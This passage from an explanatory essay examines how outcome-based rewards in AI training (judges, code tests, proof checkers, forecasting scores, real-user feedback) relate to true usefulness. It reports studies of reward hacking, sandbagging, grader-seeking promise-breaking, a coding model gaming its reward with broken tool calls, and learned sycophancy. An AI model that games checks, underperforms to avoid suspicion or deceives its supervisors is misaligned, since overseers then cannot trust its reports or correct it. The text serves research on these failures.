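The shopping experiments give the clearest evidence that changing the judge is different from changing when it judges. Liang and colleagues used the same AI judge throughout training but varied when it gave its rating. When it rated the service straight after the conversation, it was about as easy to mislead as a hopeful customer, and true utility fell to −0.71. True utility rose to 0.18 when the judge learned the result before rating.

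A scoring guide can still bring past results into training. If a trial finds that a treatment harms patients, experts can write a rule that takes points off any answer recommending it, and an AI judge can apply the rule to millions of answers. Those scores then reflect what happened to the patients in the trial. But if the model recommends a treatment that nobody has tried, there are no results to base a rule on, and the judge can only assess how reasonable the recommendation sounds.

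## What is selected when a checker marks mathematics and code

Mathematics and code allow a stricter test than an AI judge's opinion, because a program can check a proof or run the code and report whether it passes, regardless of how well the answer reads.

### From eight answers to a changed model

A common way to train on such checks is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Like the training of Rufus-Air, it scores several answers to one question against each other. The checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and GRPO converts the reward into an advantage:

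advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, and a larger advantage means a stronger push.

Suppose the question is (36 + 22) × 6, and two of the model's eight answers give the correct result, 348. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73. Each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58.

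| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

The rarer a correct answer is, the more strongly training reinforces it. The size of an error makes no difference, so a wrong answer of 349 gets the same −0.58 as a wrong answer of three million.

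Groups that give no signal can stall training. *Search-RSI* (2026) reports that when models learned to search for information using a fixed pool of tasks, the average reward approached 0.7, and by then every attempt in most groups had the same outcome. The paper proposes continually adding tasks that the model solves about half the time.

### When the check is the goal itself

The reward is closest to the goal in formal proofs. In Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, someone writes the theorem and every step of the proof as code, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows from what came before.

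Lean accepts a valid proof whether or not anyone uses it, so strictly this isn't selection by outcomes as defined here. But if the goal is a valid proof of a stated theorem, later events don't matter, because a valid proof stays valid. The reward and the goal are then the same, so selection on the reward can't work against the goal. No custom had such a close link between signal and goal. A Tukanoan woman could at best see which households looked healthy, and their health also depended on land, luck and many other habits.

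Much of the training in mathematics uses a weaker check, which only compares the model's final answer with a stored one. A model that adds 36 and 22 wrongly, then makes a second mistake that cancels the first, still earns the full reward for giving the stored answer, 348.

Models have improved greatly in domains where proofs can be checked. In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which says roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than in the worst case. A team of mathematicians proved it in two dimensions in 2019. Yang (2026) reports in *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* that an OpenAI model proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026, and that OpenAI had the proof in Lean the next day. The proof depends on a newly constructed auxiliary differential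 equation. It also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case in 2025.

The proof doesn't show how much of this ability came from verifiable rewards. The model had also learned from mathematicians' writing, and the Lean version came after it had found its argument.

Lean also doesn't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. If the assumptions in the formal version contradict each other, anything follows from them, and Lean will accept a proof that has no bearing on the original problem. On 6 October, OpenAI released full or partial solutions to several hundred open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI's model had attempted, and found that 42 percent came with a complete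 Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. In notes quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warns that some results without a Lean version "could have issues".

A checker can't judge whether a theorem was worth proving. "58 × 6 = 348" is a theorem, and a valid proof of it passes just as a proof of the local smoothing conjecture does. People judged importance when they decided which problems counted as major. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised better citations and explanations in future papers, neither of which affects whether Lean accepts a proof.

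A proof can also be valid long before it is useful. Along with the local smoothing proof, OpenAI announced a Lean-checked disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems, which hundreds of papers had relied on. Yang notes that the disproof may help researchers find faster algorithms, but that finding and using them will take much more work. If the reward depended only on whether Lean accepted the proof, the model would receive the full reward before anyone had found or used a faster algorithm.

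### Code that passes its tests

Software tests run the code, so they come closer than proof checkers to selecting by real-world outcomes. But a test lasts only seconds or minutes and covers only situations its author thought of.

Suppose a cooperative wants a program that calculates how many days each sack of flour has been in store. One version numbers the days of the year and subtracts the arrival day's number from today's. It passes every test that uses dates in March and April, but on 1 January it gives −363 days for flour stored on 30 December. If training used only those tests, a model would earn the same reward for this version as for a correct one.

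An experienced programmer would probably notice the mistake by reading the code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with the judgment of people who read the code. In *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), it gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' own tests on 38 percent of the tasks, but METR judged that none of it was ready for the projects to accept. The code that passed still needed an average of 26 more minutes of work, mostly because of missing tests, missing documentation and poor code quality.

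In METR's later study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real bug reports. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and adjusted the estimate for how often they rejected those.

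Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The models also had no chance to revise their patches after a maintainer's comments, as a human contributor would. Still, for these models, passing the tests clearly did not guarantee that a patch was fit to keep.

A maintainer's decision about a patch is a better guide than a test to how the code will perform in use, but it is still a prediction, because the maintainer reads the patch before anyone depends on it. A patch may pass both the test and the maintainer's review and still contain a security hole that an attacker finds a year later.

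Tests also leave out behaviour that never arises in training. *LegoEnv* (2026) describes practice environments in which a model uses software tools and a program checks the result. Every request requires the model to change something. After supervised training, two of the weaker models became five to eight percentage points worse at recognising when no available tool suited a request, because nothing in the environments rewarded declining. Another run used the checks as rewards for a stronger model. Its pass rate on a separate test rose from 37.6 percent to between 38.3 and 41.3 percent within 40 steps, then stopped improving while its training reward continued to rise. A developer watching only the reward would have thought the model was still improving in general.

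### Passing the check without doing the task

A model can also pass a test by interfering with it or by finding out the expected result. A pass obtained through this kind of reward hacking is no evidence that the model solved the problem.

If the checker misses cheating, the advantages in the table mean that training reinforces it most strongly on problems the model can't solve honestly. Suppose the model can't solve a programming problem, but one of its eight attempts passes by cheating. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, more than an honest solution would get on a problem the model solves half the time.

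*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases of current models cheating on tasks. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than it had for any other public model in the same setup. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, saying that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

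Developers can repair a faulty test once they find the fault. They have a harder time with a model that has learned to work out what the grader, the program that scores its answers, will reward. When the grader rewards what the developers intended, this model gives the same answers as one that is trying to do what they intended. Both earn the same reward, so training cannot favor the second.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that had included no safety training. They further trained one copy of each version on invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy got documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor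 not to use a certain file-editing tool, when breaking the promise was the way to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. Someone who tested only that copy would have thought it very trustworthy. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same widening gap.

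The researchers also tried harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, while choices among those three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but smaller and sometimes uncertain on the other two. The researchers checked whether later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, along with several other explanations, and found that none accounted for the pattern. The results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, because that model had safety training.

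Reward hacking seems to encourage the same tendency. The average shift toward the grader's supposed preferences in code was 33 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version of it that had learned to cheat on tests. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. If a developer spreads 10,000 training steps evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets about 1,000 chances to be rewarded, compared with about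 ten if there are a thousand kinds. In both cases, working out what the grader rewards can help in all 10,000 steps.

But careful, honest problem-solving also works across many tasks, so varied training should favour that too. Which of the two gains more presumably depends on how often the graders are wrong and how easily the model can infer what they check.

### Habits that spread along with correct answers

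Even a checker that never makes a mistake can spread a bad habit. Suppose that one training step multiplies each answer's probability by 1 plus a small number *η* times its advantage. In the group of eight with two correct answers, the Price equation then gives, for any feature of the answers,

change in the feature's share = *η* × 0.433 × (share among correct answers − share among wrong answers)

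If both correct answers happened to follow a user's suggestion, and two of the six wrong ones did too, the change is *η* × 0.433 × (1 − 0.33), or about 0.29*η*. Following suggestions becomes more common even though the program checked only the arithmetic.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, tested this on a model with half a billion parameters. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions with four options, and each prompt mentioned that somebody had suggested one of the options. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In different runs, the suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time. Each run used 1,600 questions, and the model answered each one eight times.

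The researchers then tested every model on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. A model that often couldn't do the sum would have done better by following the training suggestions than by guessing among four options, which succeeds 25 percent of the time. Soubki and colleagues also estimated the covariance at each training step, and the running total closely matched the measured change in the models' tendency to follow suggestions.

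Commercial models are much better at arithmetic and train on far more varied tasks, so the effect may be much weaker in them. But the experiment shows that a developer can't rule out flattery by replacing raters with a perfect checker. If the woman with the flour mentions that a friend recommended sacks, a model with this habit is more likely to recommend them too, and no checker will penalize the answer.

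### Whether the gains carry over to advice

A program could check parts of her question about the flour. For example, if she has 60 kilograms and each tin holds 8, she needs eight tins, and a model trained on mathematics should get that right. But no program can check whether the flour will stay dry in those tins in her kitchen. A model with a false belief about tins could calculate the number correctly and still give bad advice.

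Training might still help with the second part, because it does more than store correct answers. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes an account in which selection acts on "cognitive patterns", meaning computations inside a model that influence its behavior. A model that earned rewards by rereading the question and looking for mistakes in its own reasoning may do the same when someone asks about flour. The habit of following suggestions could carry over too.

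In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite a first set of tests of open-ended AI research, in which agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions but expert reviewers rejected both papers. We would expect such a gap if training with verifiable rewards mainly improved performance on verifiable tasks. However, two papers are a very small sample, and even with a gap, this training could be improving open-ended ability too, only more slowly.

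Some developers try to make advice checkable by listing criteria for a good answer and rewarding the model for each one it meets. *CoCA* (2026) does this for medicine and science. In medicine, its answers became much longer than those of a comparison method as its reward rose. In science, its answers grew until about the middle of training and then became shorter while the reward kept improving, so scoring by criteria does not inevitably produce the extra length seen in medicine. The longer medical answers may have included warnings that patients need, or they may only have covered more items on the list. The reward can't distinguish these possibilities because it is calculated from the criteria, without any patient having followed the advice.

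The best evidence that training effects carry over broadly comes from training that targets good conduct directly. OpenAI reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved a model's behaviour on a range of other tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, using 100 training steps with 32 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt. The model improved in subject areas left out of its training, and asking it to play a hostile character became less effective at making it behave badly. The results were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial training data was not good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve.

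## Rewards taken from events that follow the answer

Raters, scoring guides and proof checkers produce a reward before anybody has used the answer. A developer could instead wait and base the reward on what happens afterward. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems should learn mainly this way.

### Prejudgement and grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton call rating an answer before its consequences are known "human prejudgement". They want grounded rewards instead, which are signals from the environment after the model has acted. A health assistant's reward could be based on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity levels, and a language tutor's on exam results.

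A person can give a grounded reward by reporting an effect. For example, a user might bake a cake from a recipe and say whether it was tasty, or report how tired an exercise session left her. An expert who approves the recipe after only reading it is prejudging it. Hindsight feedback from a real user is therefore a grounded reward, while simulated hindsight feedback only predicts one.

Their main argument is that a rater can't reward a strategy whose merits she doesn't recognise, so her judgement limits what the model can discover. Suppose everyone in a village wrongly believes that boiling alone makes bitter manioc safe. A rater from that village would mark down an answer that recommended waiting two more days. A reward based on a family's health could correct this mistake, but only if someone was still measuring their health when symptoms appeared.

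Grounded rewards are still proxies. A family's praise for the bread is grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense, but a cook could earn it by souring the dough with vinegar, which would leave more cyanide in the bread. A health assistant rewarded for lowering users' resting heart rates could recommend a drug that slows the heart, even to users who don't need it.

Silver and Sutton partly anticipate this problem. They suggest that a second neural network could combine many signals to suit the user's goal, and that the user's satisfaction could adjust the combination over time. If a user's measurements improved while she felt dreadful, her complaints would change what the assistant was rewarded for. This should help with harms she notices, but it makes her approval the final test again, and she may approve of something that is slowly hurting her.

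The chapter is a proposal and reports no experiments of its own. Sutton also has a commercial interest in the idea. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

### What a system comes to want

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give AI systems the goals their designers intend, objects that a measurable reward doesn't determine what goals a system develops. One reason is reward hacking. For example, a powerful enough agent rewarded according to a user's fitness data might earn the most reward by forcing the user to exercise endlessly.

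His other reason would apply even if the reward were well chosen. Training gives an agent its own estimate of which plans are good, and in a new situation the agent acts on that estimate, because the reward comes only afterwards. Byrnes's example is that many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, even though their brains would reward them for taking it. We think these people are being sensible, but a designer who had relied on the reward to determine what they wanted would think that something had gone wrong.

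Byrnes doesn't think Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward solves this. He argues that if every mixture of a hundred signals would lead a powerful agent to dangerous plans, a clever way of choosing among the mixtures doesn't help. His argument depends mostly on that premise, which he supports with examples rather than a proof. He accepts that developers can keep finding and correcting bad behaviour for some time, but he worries about future agents that learn almost everything through reinforcement and plan well enough to avoid correction. He thinks a solution probably exists, though nobody has found it.

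A milder version of the objection already matters for advice. A health assistant that has learned to produce good readings, much as the models had learned what their grader rewards, could have the same record as one that has learned to improve people's health.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on what its users do. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the method in a March 2026 company post, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Composer had previously learned mainly in simulated environments, which can reproduce a computer quite faithfully, but the person using it is much harder to simulate.

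Cursor releases a version of Composer and records how people respond to it. Users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, uses the rewards to adjust the model's parameters, and tests the new version. If nothing has become much worse, the new version replaces the old one. The cycle takes about five hours.

Cursor tested the result by comparing versions of Composer 1.5 on real users. Edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13 percent less often, and delays fell by 10.3 percent. These gains are small, and the figures deserve some caution because Cursor sells the product and the post doesn't give the starting rates or the number of users. But the figures measure what people did with the code, which none of the coding tests described earlier could do.

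Composer also found ways to cheat. To read a file or run a command, it has to write a tool call in a particular format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, and Composer learned to write broken calls when it was likely to fail a task. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the model fails a certain kind of task 80 percent of the time. A genuine attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns nothing. Discarded examples can't directly make broken calls more likely, but every punished attempt makes genuine attempts less likely and so shifts probability to the alternatives, including broken calls. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

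Composer learned a second trick, which was to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. This was harder to recognise as a trick because clarifying questions are often useful. But the reward never gave Composer an incentive to stop asking, and its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

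Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because they want to get something done and complain when they can't. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. This argument is plausible for failures that users can see. But if Composer had written the program that miscalculates the age of the cooperative's flour every January, and had done so in April, the user would have kept the edit, and Composer would have received its reward about nine months before the error appeared.

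Cursor expects its agents to take on longer tasks and hear from users only every few hours. Feedback would then be rarer but more informative, because users would judge finished work.

### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Public events give developers many more outcomes. A model can estimate the chance that a court will rule a certain way by Friday, and on Friday the developer can score the estimate.

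The usual measure is the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. If the event's true chance is *q*, the average cost of forecasting *p* is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. For an event with an 80 percent chance, a forecast of 0.8 costs 0.16 on average, while claiming certainty costs 0.20 and always saying 50 percent costs 0.25. A model therefore can't gain on average by exaggerating its confidence.

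In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the negative of this score as the reward for a 14-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and 100,000 more generated by a company's software. They gave the model each question once, in date order, with news headlines published before the forecast.

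The training method could undo the honesty that the Brier score encourages. Suppose an event has a 90 percent chance of happening and the model makes four forecasts, two of 0.9 and two of 1. The forecasts of 1 score 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't, so they score worse on average. But GRPO, the method described for mathematics, divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, which makes the small gain and the large loss equally big. Because the gain occurs nine times out of ten, training then favours the forecasts of 1. Turtel and colleagues saw this shift towards extreme forecasts. With standard GRPO and no other safeguards, 39.3 percent of forecasts were below 10 percent or above 90 percent, compared with 7.9 percent when they left out the division.

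In a later study, *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 events that took between days and several weeks to resolve. The reward was a logarithmic score, like the one used in pretraining. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved by 27 percent, from 0.247 to 0.179. The gain is large, but the original model was barely better than always answering 50 percent. The events had already resolved when training began, so training didn't have to wait for the outcomes.

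*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) waited for events to happen before rewarding the model. The system collects about 2,000 new questions a day, such as whether Dallas will reach a certain temperature, and keeps 500. An agent searches the web and makes its forecasts in the evening, and the system looks up the answers the next evening. Three small models became more accurate over eight days of this training. The system discarded about 36 percent of the questions because no answer was available at the scheduled time, so outcomes that arrived later had no influence on the models.

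*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used somewhat longer forecasting periods, with forecasts on 2,113 Polymarket questions made 7 to 90 days before the answer. The model did its own searching during training. Once trained, it did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 percent of the cost, though Opus 4.5 was no longer a leading model by then. Both models did slightly worse than they would have by always answering 50 percent. The questions were hard because the researchers had excluded those on which the market was nearly certain.

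| Study and test questions | Trained model | Comparison model | Betting market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025), 1,265 questions | 0.190 | 0.202 (OpenAI's o1) | 0.151 |
| Turtel and colleagues (2026), 293 questions | 0.179 | 0.211 (Qwen3-235B) | not reported |
| Afifi and colleagues, 265 questions | 0.254 | 0.256 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.189 |

Lower Brier scores are better, but each row uses different questions, so scores are mainly comparable within a row. In both studies that report a market price, the market price scored clearly better than the trained model.

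Several of these researchers have commercial interests. Everyone on the 2026 Turtel paper and three of the five people on the 2025 paper work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software generated the extra 100,000 questions. Afifi and colleagues work at the company Future Principle and received computing credits from Prime Intellect, Amazon and Google. FutureWorld comes from Chinese universities and research institutes and had academic funding.

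Outcomes are also a noisy guide to the quality of a forecast. If an event has an 80 percent chance of happening, a poor forecast of 0.2 will score better than a good forecast of 0.8 one time in five. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists this noise among the main difficulties, along with the shortage of similar events to learn from.

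Some developers have gone back to prejudgement for this reason. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, examined 150 attempts at 30 live questions and found that attempts with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as those without. They then trained a forecaster without showing it any outcomes. An AI judge scored how well the model searched, weighed evidence and revised its estimates. On 229 questions from a public benchmark, it reached a Brier score of 0.151, compared with 0.184 for GPT-5.5 and 0.198 for the model they started from. Some of the gain came from a better way of organising the model's notes, but the result shows that outcome rewards aren't the only way to get accurate forecasts. The researchers still used outcomes to check whether their judge's standards had worked.

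### Why a good forecaster may give bad advice

A forecast is scored against an event it did not cause, but advice should be scored by what happens because somebody followed it. The model's prediction does not change the temperature in Dallas, whereas its advice partly determines whether the woman's flour spoils.

This makes it much easier to train on forecasts. Afifi and colleagues had their model attempt each question eight times, so about 2,100 events were enough to score almost 17,000 forecasts. The woman has only one kitchen, but a developer would need at least eight batches of flour to compare eight ways of storing it.

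It also means that a model that forecasts perfectly can still give bad advice. Suppose storing flour in tins instead of sacks halves the risk that it will spoil, and people in damp houses, who know they have a problem, mostly buy tins. Four-fifths of the households that use tins live in damp houses, compared with one-fifth of those that use sacks.

| Chance that flour spoils | Damp house | Dry house | All households using it |
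|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Tins | 30% | 5% | 25% |

A model given only the container each household uses gets its best Brier score by forecasting 20 percent for sacks and 25 percent for tins. Advice based on those forecasts would favor sacks, but a household that switched from tins would double its risk. Training on more forecasting questions of the same kind would only reinforce the two figures.

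The model could avoid this mistake if it also had data on which houses were damp. Assigning the containers at random would also work, because damp houses would then be equally common in both groups. Companies do something similar when they give different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. In ordinary life, people choose for their own reasons that a forecaster often doesn't know.

Forecasting skill should help most where the user's action has no effect on the event. If the woman wants to dry her flour outdoors, she needs to know whether it will rain, and her plans won't change the weather. Small bets are similar, and a bettor needs little advice beyond an accurate probability. In the 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues simulated a one-share bet on every test question, and their model made $52, compared with $39 for o1.

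A forecast can also influence the event it predicts, and Lee and colleagues mention such self-fulfilling predictions as a risk. If a health assistant tells a user that he will probably give up exercising, he may give up because of it, and the assistant will get a good score for discouraging him. Training on events that are already over avoids this problem, because nobody involved could have read the forecast.

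None of these experiments measured whether people who followed the trained models' advice did better. Han and colleagues found that training on yes-or-no questions also improved answers to multiple-choice and numerical ones, but those answers were still forecasts. Related skills don't always develop together. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports a gap between scientific reasoning and forecasting, which seem at least as closely related as forecasting and giving advice.

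The most likely benefit for advice is better calibration, meaning that events a model gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. A model whose stated confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong is a safer adviser, even if its ideas are no better. In the 2026 Turtel study, training roughly halved the calibration error on Metaculus questions.

Silver and Sutton suggest a way to link forecasting more closely to advice, in which an assistant forecasts the effects of its own recommendations. For example, it could predict how a user's heart rate or sleep would change if it recommended a gym, make the recommendation, and correct its prediction afterwards. But it would see the results of only the recommendations it made.

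### Rewards from the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid much of this difficulty, because researchers choose what to test and can measure the result. *Aligning protein-generative models to experimental fitness with ProteinDPO* adapts a method that normally trains chat models on human preferences. The prompt is a protein's structure, and the answer is a sequence of amino acids that should fold into it. Training uses laboratory measurements of which sequence is more stable, in place of a rater's choice between two answers. *Steering generative models for protein design*, a review, describes similar training to produce brighter versions of a fluorescent protein.

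Here the measurement is an effect of making the protein, so this counts as selection by outcomes for stability or brightness. It doesn't select for the results of later uses, since a very stable protein could still make a useless or harmful drug.

Companies want to do this on a much larger scale. Periodic Labs, a startup whose goals include finding new superconductors, is building automated laboratories for its AI systems. The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality* describes the plan as using physical experiments to supply the reinforcement-learning signal. Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025) quotes the company's launch statement, which says the laboratories will also produce negative results. Researchers rarely publish these, so they would fill a gap in the text that models learn from. These are still plans rather than results, and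 the company has investors to satisfy.

Biomedical results take longer to arrive than results in coding or next-day forecasting. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) writes that AI systems for biomedical research will have to reason over days to months and learn from feedback that is sparse, delayed and noisy. A biological test is slow and expensive and may settle only part of the question, whereas a system working in mathematics can check many candidates at almost no cost. Silver and Sutton proposed rewards based on ordinary users' health measurements, which seem even further off. No developer appears to have published a training run that rewards a general assistant for its users' sleep or heart rates.

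Developers may fall back on prediction when an experiment would give a clear answer but take too much computation. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains a model to propose better ways of training other models. Testing one proposal properly would mean training a model with it, and reinforcement learning requires a great many proposals. A second language model, whose parameters stay fixed, therefore predicts each proposal's gain from records of earlier experiments. The reward is based on that prediction, so a proposal can earn a high reward without anyone running the experiment.

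## Why consequences that take years hardly reach training

A developer can quickly see the results of code edits and next-day forecasts. Much of the advice people want from an assistant has effects that take years to appear. Advice on when to give babies peanuts is an unusually well-documented case. For years experts gave advice that turned out to be wrong, and a trial later measured the result.

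### The advice to keep peanuts from babies

British guidelines in 1998 and American ones in 2000 advised families at high risk of allergy to keep allergenic foods out of their babies' diets. The American guidelines recommended no dairy products before the age of one, no eggs before two, and no peanuts, nuts or fish before three. They rested on the theory that a food eaten too early could sensitise a baby's immune system. Leo, Dean and Chan (2012), in *What are the beliefs of pediatricians and dietitians regarding complementary food introduction*, note that the American guidelines presented no evidence for these ages. McCarthy writes in *Peanut Allergy*, a guide for parents, that American paediatricians officially dropped the advice in 2008 because avoidance didn't help.

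Around then, British researchers found that peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in the UK as among Israeli children of similar ancestry. British babies rarely ate peanuts in their first year, while Israeli babies usually started at about seven months, often with Bamba, a puffed maize snack made with peanut butter.

Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy*, tested whether the difference in diet was the cause. Their trial, LEAP, enrolled 640 babies aged four to ten months who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both, but excluded any whose skin already reacted strongly to peanut. The researchers randomly assigned each baby either to eat peanut several times a week or to avoid it until age five, then tested nearly all of them by feeding them peanut under supervision.

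| Skin test at the start | Allergic at five, avoided peanut | Allergic at five, ate peanut |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Mild reaction | 35.3% | 10.6% |
| All babies | 17.2% | 3.2% |

The totals come from *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy*, which calculates that feeding peanut to seven such babies prevents about one allergy. American guidance reversed in August 2015, and full guidelines followed in 2017. The American Academy of Pediatrics reports that peanut allergy among children up to the age of three then fell by 27.2 percent. Other things may have changed over the same years, but a fall is what LEAP's results would lead us to expect. Those results appeared 17 years after the first British guidelines.

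### What approval would have taught a model

Suppose a developer in 2001 had today's training methods, and the mother of a baby with severe eczema asked its model when she could offer peanut butter. Answer A is to wait until the child is three. Answer B is to have the baby tested and, if the result allows, start within weeks. A paediatrician who followed the guidelines of the time would have preferred answer A, and answer B would have lost points under a scoring guide based on them.

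If 80 percent of raters preferred answer A and the model started out giving both answers equally often, training with β at 2 would raise A's share to 94 percent. Among 1,000 babies like those in LEAP whose parents followed the model's advice, the expected number of peanut allergies would rise from 102 to about 164, while raters' approval of the model's answers would also rise throughout training.

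The raters' experience would not have helped much. A doctor seeing an allergic five-year-old who had never eaten peanuts could easily conclude that the family had been right to be careful. Opinions also changed slowly. When Leo and colleagues surveyed practitioners in British Columbia in 2010, two years after the official advice had changed, paediatricians still advised delaying peanut and egg more often than other foods. Most dietitians advised no delay, so a model's answer could have depended on which profession the developer hired.

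Rewarding an assistant for early outcomes might have worked no better than rewarding it for approval. In LEAP, seven babies assigned to eat peanut reacted to their first supervised taste, which the babies assigned to avoid peanut were not given. Over the whole trial, Du Toit and colleagues recorded 4,527 adverse events among the peanut eaters and 4,287 among the avoiders. The excess was mostly mild or moderate complaints such as colds, stomach upsets and hives. An assistant rewarded for the baby's comfort that week would have learned to recommend avoidance.

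### Between an answer and its result

Suppose a developer bases the reward on whether the child is allergic at five. The model that gave the advice will probably have been replaced by then. Cursor's training cycle takes about five hours, so five years is nearly 8,800 cycles.

Even a short trial can publish its results after a newer model has replaced the one it tested. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool that checks the work of clinicians in Kenya. The trial enrolled patients between April and July 2025, and the tool used GPT-4o (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and the trial's results came out the following summer.

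A developer can partly overcome the delay by storing the question, the answer and the eventual result, then using them to train a later model. Turtel and colleagues trained their forecaster on events that were already over. But if the old model never suggested giving infants peanuts early, a developer could not learn the effect of doing so from five years of its records.

Getting the result at all is harder. LEAP's staff phoned families every week until the baby turned one, and less often after that. They examined the children at 12, 30 and 60 months, and found out for 628 of the 640 whether they were allergic. A chatbot developer usually has only the conversation, and the mother may never mention peanuts again. If her child becomes allergic, a clinic will note it in the child's medical record, which isn't linked to her chatbot account.

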